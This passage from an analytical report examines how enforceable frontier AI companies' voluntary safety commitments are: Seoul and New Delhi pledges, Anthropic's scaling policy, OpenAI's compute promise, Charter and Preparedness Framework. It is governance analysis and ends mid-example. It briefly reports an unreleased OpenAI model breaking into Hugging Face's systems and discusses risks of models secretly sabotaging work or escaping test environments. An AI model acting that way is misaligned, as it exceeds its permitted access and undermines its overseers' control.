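The parliamentarians could point to the signatories' promises to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations, to be open about how they were implementing the commitments, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. Google had been slow to report the capabilities and limitations of a model that anyone could try.

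But none of those promises has a deadline. The text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, which Google said it had done, but not to publish the results on the day of release. Google can therefore say it reported late but kept its promise. The parliamentarians had a good argument that safety information is most useful when a model comes out, but their claim that Google had agreed to that timing was weaker. A clause requiring a report "before or at release" would have settled the dispute.

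Google described the model as "experimental," and the Seoul text doesn't settle whether a public trial counts as deployment.

The cases against xAI and Google differ in merit, but critics could name both companies because each had signed a list of duties that applied to it individually, and because the relevant events were public. Anyone could see the date on xAI's draft and the release of Gemini without a model card. If the text had promised only that "the industry" would be transparent, Google could have pointed to its rivals' published model cards as evidence that the promise was being kept.

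Naming the company produced an answer from Google but little else. The parliamentarians could ask questions and pass judgement, which made them something like a forum in Bovens's sense, but they had no agreed way to require a reply, and Google gave its answer to a magazine. The two governments that announced the commitments didn't set up a procedure for complaints. The British government's page for the commitments lists one update, the addition of the new signatories in February 2025, and has no record of which companies kept their promises.

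*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post about the original announcement, anticipated part of this problem. It described the commitments as close to the best anyone could hope for, but warned that people paid almost no attention to the content of existing frameworks or whether companies followed them. SaferAI, METR and Zhu have since read the frameworks very closely, but still no one has the authority to act on what they find.

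### The New Delhi commitments

The next set of company promises from these summits came in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, a year after the Paris deadline. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven companies that joined the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments". Seven had signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian.

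The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems, and to improve how they test those systems in different languages and cultures. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the usage data should help policymakers understand AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and that better testing should make models more reliable for people who don't speak English.

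The deadline for the promise on usage data is the next summit, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027. Anyone will be able to check whether each company has published something by then, but it will be harder to judge whether it has published enough, because a single page of percentages could pass as "insights". Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing studies of how people use their models, so a fair count in Geneva should treat them the same way the count above treats companies that had frameworks before Seoul.

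The promise on languages is much weaker. It has no deadline of its own, no list of languages and no minimum standard, so a company that added one test in Hindi could claim to have kept it. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme begun by the G7 that publishes companies' answers to standard questions. That would put the answers in one place, but it wouldn't mean anyone had checked them.

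Neither promise deals with the severe risks the Seoul text was about. Stuart Russell told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied. He said people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control with great urgency, but these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

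The summit doesn't appear to have followed up the Seoul pledges either. Its two company commitments don't mention safety frameworks, and neither Nolan nor the Asia Group reports any review of the eight frameworks that were by then a year overdue. This may be partly because the summits' purpose had changed. Some policymakers told Nolan that the Paris meeting had begun a shift from governance towards commerce, and that New Delhi often felt like a trade fair. Mistral was one of the companies without a framework, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech in New Delhi about the danger of depending on AI providers that could cut off access at any moment.

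## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, eight months before the Seoul signatories promised to write similar documents. At first, Anthropic committed to meeting every safeguard in the policy, almost regardless of what its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and the most demanding safeguards are now in the second category.

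### The promise of 2023

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became dangerous in one of several specified ways, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards before going any further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic says it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what much stronger models would need.

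According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It was clear who had to act and what they had to do, but compliance was harder to check because Anthropic tested its own models and decided whether they had reached a threshold.

Even this promise had exceptions based on what others did. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall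 danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic now describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, which overlooks these exceptions.

The early policy was precise enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests also omitted standard ways of eliciting a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to give the promised warning well before models reached the danger point. Anthropic judged that these violations posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the exact safety margin with a more general requirement.

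Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, and rushed tests may well be worse than late ones. But Anthropic itself decided how much breaking the rules mattered, and it also rewrote them.

The policy's main product was the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users type and what the model writes, and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. They also include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy. This is probably the best evidence that a single-company commitment changed an AI company's behavior, although it comes from the company itself. Some competitors have since built similar classifiers, which could mean that they followed Anthropic's example or that Anthropic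 might have built its own even without the policy.

In the same month, Anthropic made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the attackers that the safeguards had to stop. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic changed the requirement in the same month it had to meet it.

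The policy also influenced other companies. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though DeepMind's framework took eight months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law.

### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026. It gave three main reasons, and only one of them was about competitors.

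It turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that when one did, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, though the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish.

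Governments had also moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites, for example, a report by the research organisation RAND that grades security for model weights from SL1 to SL5. RAND describes SL5, which should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible".

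Anthropic's argument about competitors is that if one company stops and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the assurance game again. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also had a more immediate reason to prepare. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. So Anthropic rewrote the promise as the conditions for stricter duties were getting closer. Anthropic openly says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

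### The company column and the industry column

The centre of the new policy is a table. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic lists its own plan beside its recommendation for the whole industry. In shortened form, version 3.4 reads:

| If AI systems can ... | Anthropic's plan as a company | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
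| Replace the rare experts needed to make new kinds of these weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND SL4 |
| Secretly sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
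| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research better security, log and monitor AI development, test models and publish reviewed reports | Make strong arguments about state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the models themselves, again with security near RAND SL4 |

The division makes little practical difference for known weapons and for sabotage, because Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard anyway. In the other two rows, its commitments fall short of its recommendations. Anthropic recommends SL4, roughly the security needed to stop ordinary operations by leading state hackers, for everyone but does not promise to reach it. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

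Anthropic has a good argument for treating this kind of security as a collective matter, since companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would need to defend their weights only against attackers outside it, not against each other. But any safeguard that Anthropic moved to the industry column changed from a commitment to a recommendation.

The table's company column also makes Anthropic's commitments look firmer than they are. For automated research, it lists things "we will" do, such as keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development. A footnote explains that the column only summarises commitments from elsewhere. Several of the automated research items come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

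Anthropic's policy no longer includes an unconditional duty to pause. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause, so Anthropic has stated an intention without taking on a duty.

### What Anthropic owes when rivals act

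Anthropic kept some duties to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. These duties are in an appendix, and the two strongest apply only once a model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic has reworded that threshold twice since February. It is now crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing power behind its models normally grows ninefold in a year, so it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9), rather than 18-fold, in one year to count as doubled progress.

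In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI tools are making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress isn't. But the change also means that models could do much of the research without crossing the threshold.

The table below shows what Anthropic owes in its three scenarios, and in a fourth that they leave uncovered.

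| Situation | What Anthropic owes | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival at or near that level can make such an argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it catches up |
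| There is strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Rivals are close, and at least one can't show that its models are safe | Only its own plan as a company | No |

A delay under this clause can last little longer than Anthropic's lead, however dangerous the model is. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and its nearest rival is four months behind. Anthropic must hold back until it can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. The promise works as intended if that takes three months, but if it takes a year, the duty lapses after about four months because the rival has caught up.

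Suppose five rivals are close behind. Anthropic has to match their level of safety only if all five can make a strong case for their own safety. If each independently has an 80% chance of being able to, the chance that all five can is about 33%. A single careless developer, possibly in another country, can release Anthropic from the duty. The other rivals also have less incentive to be careful, since none of them can bring Anthropic under the clause by its own care alone.

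The duty to copy better safeguards is easier to trigger, because it takes only one rival and doesn't require a highly capable model. If Google found a much better way to protect its model weights at a reasonable cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match that protection, but could keep releasing models in the meantime.

Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals lagged dangerously behind. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals are all demonstrably careful. The two approaches might lead to similar behaviour with perfect information, but Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't know enough to tell whether those conditions are met. It would then stay at the lower standard, whereas the old policy would have kept it at the higher one.

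### Risk Reports, reviewers and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced a firm duty to pause with more duties to explain itself. It committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It published the first in February 2026 and another in August, which is consistent with the schedule.

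Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is organised so that critics can challenge individual steps in its argument. It addresses misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, through a series of numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

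However, the decisions are made by insiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible because competitors' behavior is the easiest excuse for a company under pressure. Anthropic probably hasn't needed the procedure so far, at least for automated research, because in August it judged that risk to be low.

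An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic hadn't declared that it had crossed the threshold in August, but METR reviewed part of the report anyway. It saw a private version and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

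Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, from a filing to the US financial regulator ahead of the company's stock market launch. An earlier filing had warned only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have reached the same view from its own data. Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to be candid, since a company that misleads investors about a material fact can be sued.

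It isn't clear which duties the announcement triggers, because they depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", while Anthropic's test now measures largely the general speed of progress. Anthropic based the announcement on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the announcement and the assessment can both be true. If Anthropic counts its next model as highly capable and heavily redacts the report on it, a full outside review will be compulsory for the first time. The clause about being in the lead would also apply if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close.

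The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists work that Anthropic wants to finish by particular dates. Anthropic sets the goals, can change them, and grades itself. By April it had marked two goals as complete: launching several ambitious research projects on security, and writing an internal report on data retention.

A third goal was to build a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The company chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success, so outsiders have to trust the result. However, Anthropic keeps the goal's original wording and target date in a public archive, which makes it harder to lower a target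 quietly after missing it.

### The slowdown of late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to "take actions" to help make that possible but did not say which. OpenAI held that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

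On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The "we" meant the industry, and the sentence didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down by itself. Anthropic's firm individual promise that day was to give outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

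*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October of that year, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models. Amodei's call came in the middle of the period, so the data can't show that Anthropic ignored it, but they do show that slowing down would have required a change of course.

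Anthropic announced a slowdown of its own on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) lists the measures. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

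The two-week waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, and may not be long enough to discover a subtle problem. But it is a single-company commitment with a specific number, so an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal records could probably check whether the company waited. The promise to keep delaying the next model if its safeguards aren't good enough is even closer to the 2023 policy, though Anthropic hasn't said what "good enough" means.

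None of these measures are in the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the latest version was still 3.4, from July. Changes to the policy need the board's approval and an entry in a public changelog, but Anthropic could shorten the waiting period without either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", and wants legislation to impose similar limits on everyone.

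### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics on the forum LessWrong and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw version 3.0 as a broken promise, while Anthropic and its employee Holden Karnofsky defended it as a more realistic commitment.

Anthropic didn't violate the terms of the old policy by replacing it. The company had always called it a living document, and no model had required a pause before the rewrite. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened. If a company can withdraw such a promise when keeping it is about to hurt, other people can't safely plan around it.

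Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He calls this a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices to attract staff and customers. This depends on people believing companies' individual commitments. Employees who turned down other jobs partly because of the pause commitment have a stronger complaint than the general public, even if they have no legal claim.

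Critics can also point out that Anthropic already had an exception for reckless rivals, so it could have kept the pause commitment and used the exception if a competitor made that necessary. Anthropic's best answer is that the exception didn't cover the case where it reached a high threshold first and the required security was beyond any single company. It would then have to stop even though no rival had done anything wrong. That is true, but the old policy was meant to make Anthropic stop in that situation.

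The company's other defence is more persuasive. It could have kept the pause commitment in name and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it always complied. Instead it said openly that it could no longer promise to meet the higher standards alone, which is better than keeping a stricter promise with a hidden loophole. But Anthropic could have gone further. It could have kept the high standard as the default and required itself to publish the evidence each time it fell short because of a rival.

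Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks in November, which complicates the case for the rewrite. The company didn't wait for its competitors, even though the delay came just after a stock market launch, when commercial pressure was presumably intense. This shows that it can exercise some restraint alone, but not that it could sustain a year-long pause, and Amodei still considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". The evidence supports firm individual promises for short delays and collective ones for long pauses better than it supports making nearly every duty to delay depend on what rivals do.

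The change has done Anthropic little visible harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave its framework the best grade. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement criticising the company's risk-taking more generally, and more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have now signed it. The statement came out the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, reports that the sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

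## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own promises

Anthropic's policy is long, and arguments about it often depend on definitions. In July 2023 OpenAI made a much simpler promise, to put a fifth of its computing power into one safety problem over four years. Although the promise came from one company and included a number and a time limit, outsiders still can't prove that OpenAI broke it.

### A fifth of the computing power

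On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is computing power, in practice mostly time on specialised chips.

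Further down the page, OpenAI restates the promise as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It devotes that compute to solving the problem rather than to the team, and adds that it expects "many teams to contribute".

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the 25 or so remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

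In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, according to six people familiar with its work. They said that the company reviewed the team's computing budget every quarter and that executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

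OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had replied to Leike on social media, thanking him and promising to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. In the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes, they neither dispute the shortage nor mention the 20%.

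Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building the models may have more influence than a separate team. But the move also broke up the group best placed to notice whether the computing power had arrived.

### Why nobody could check the figure

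One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. In the table, 100 units stand for a year's use of all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 or 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 |

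The most generous reading would give the team four times as much compute as either of the others. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That would be far too little under the first two readings, but the third would allow a share that small in the early years.

OpenAI could argue that it hasn't broken its promise yet, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and it could count other teams' work towards the total. The wording doesn't rule out this defence, though it would be strained. OpenAI announced the figure to show how urgent the problem was, and few readers would have guessed that most of the computing power might arrive in the final year.

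The words "to date" also fix the promised amount while the company keeps growing. If OpenAI now has ten times the computing power it had in July 2023, 20% of the old total would be only 2% of the new one. A reported share of 1% or 2% therefore means little unless we know which total it refers to. It is also unclear whether "secured" covers chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used on this problem. Only OpenAI has both numbers. It has a commercial reason to keep the first one secret, since competitors could use it to estimate how large a model OpenAI could train. An auditor could have confirmed the percentage without publishing either number, but the announcement didn't provide for an audit.

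Staff were the only other people who could have raised the alarm, and they had good reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the paperwork.

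So the promise had a clear actor, OpenAI, but no forum, in Bovens's sense, that could make the company produce the figures. OpenAI got bad publicity and lost several safety researchers, some of whom might have left anyway. Because the promise named one company, people knew whom to ask, but OpenAI could still decline to answer.

OpenAI has since made a vaguer statement on the same subject. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. Axios gives no percentage, and without one, almost any increase would satisfy the statement.

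### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race that left no time for safety.

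This is a competitor-contingent commitment, but it works differently from the ones in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would have to stop competing only if the rival in the lead were also careful. It could keep racing a careless rival, though that is when a slower race might matter most. OpenAI presumably didn't want to promise its help to a project it considered dangerous.

The Charter says that a typical trigger for OpenAI to stop competing with a rival "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details settled case by case. The rival must also be likely to build AGI before OpenAI does, and the leaders of an AI company will seldom conclude that they are losing. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years but gave itself 70%, Anthropic would have passed the 50% mark, but OpenAI could keep competing because it would expect to finish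 first.

The Charter also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or close to AGI. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. That alone doesn't show that the clause applies, because automating AI research isn't the same as outperforming people at most valuable work, and OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI. No outsider can require OpenAI to assess whether the clause applies or to publish its assessment.

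The clause may have been weakened early on. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an account by the New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, listed keeping the clause as his top safety demand, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Farrow and Marantz write that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and that Altman doesn't remember this.

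A veto on mergers wouldn't stop OpenAI from helping a rival in other ways, such as sharing research or lending computing power, and the published Charter doesn't mention merging. But the episode suggests that a company can leave a promise on its website while signing a private contract that makes the promise harder to carry out.

### Whether the Charter clause still stands

In October 2025 the clause gained some official support. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to OpenAI turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders.

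Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's new public benefit corporation (PBC) must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, lists a similar commitment that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

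This means a public official can question OpenAI about the Charter and take it to court, which was never true of the computing promise. It is less clear what the official could win. A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had published the Charter, but it would find it much harder to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI, and careful enough, that OpenAI had to stop competing with it.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the condition as a renewed commitment. The group of critics, which includes a former OpenAI employee, added that the condition would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and that the certificate didn't include it.

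Under the restructuring, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with "safety and security issues". They would have to ignore the cost to investors of giving up the race if that counts as one of these issues, but could consider it if giving up the race counts as a business decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

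OpenAI then published a new set of principles in April 2026. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they do not mention stepping aside for a competitor, and calls this a "180-degree shift". That description is too strong if the Charter remains in force, since a company can leave a promise out of a new document without withdrawing it. In June 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact.

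OpenAI committed in *Our principles* to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so it should announce it if it has abandoned the clause. That September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still held to the clause, and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The clause still stands on paper, but outsiders have very little reason to expect OpenAI to act on it and cannot show that it should already have done so.

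### The Preparedness Framework and the pause over Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more practical than the Charter. The April 2025 version, still current in September 2026, sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability opens new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards adequate for that level, it must "halt further development".

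In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios reports that the company paused two weeks of one kind of training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many related research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

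This is some of the best evidence that a company's own promise can slow it down, but the framework may not have been the only cause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure to respond. The company said its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the break-in.

Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with the pause but criticises how OpenAI ended it. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it hadn't. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The group argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have been following a standard it had already written.

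OpenAI can respond that it specified safeguards for Astra, though not in the Preparedness Framework itself. The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has decided what the Critical standard requires, so the company controls both the pause and the condition for ending it. OpenAI also left this duty out of a separate framework it published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, though OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

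OpenAI has at least some internal supervision. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee on safety and security, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had met no resistance. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it can't tell how strict the committee's standards are.

### When a rival is careless

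Even these duties depend partly on what other companies do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says that it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
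2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is much the same as for the exception Anthropic added in 2024, that a less guarded model adds little risk once a rival's less guarded model is available. This is most convincing for misuse, since criminals could switch to the rival's model. It is weaker for accidents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models less likely to escape their test environment and so is a poor reason for OpenAI to monitor them less.

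The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three conditions, because anyone can check whether OpenAI has made one. OpenAI itself judges whether the first is met. Checking the third depends on what the rival discloses. The third also sets a low minimum, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective.

OpenAI may also be able to avoid the public acknowledgement. Elsewhere in the framework, it lists the "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things its internal safety group considers when judging whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by a rival could therefore affect an ordinary decision without OpenAI formally invoking the clause. The stricter conditions may be meant to cover these decisions too, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

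In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of similarly capable models adopts them, and it recommended these safeguards to the whole industry. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, most recently in April 2026, so this may no longer be its position.

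Protecting model weights illustrates Google DeepMind's point. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a competitor, stronger security at Google protects Google's property but may do little for public safety.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both made some of their safeguards depend on their rivals, but OpenAI's clause is easier to enforce because it sets a duty that OpenAI can relax only after a particular event. Google DeepMind's passage left open whether it would adopt the measures at all, and didn't specify how many other companies had to do the same or whether it would announce a decision not to adopt them. Since eight of the twenty Seoul signatories never published a full framework, Google DeepMind could have argued from the start that too few companies had acted.

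Google does not appear to have used the passage as an excuse. When British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google replied that it had kept them and did not argue that other companies had done less.

### Two companies that both keep their word

Clauses like these can also interact. Suppose Companies A and B are each about to finish a model that can help with cyberattacks, and that we can measure safeguards on a scale from 0 to 10. Both companies are now at level 5, and their experts agree that the new models need level 8.

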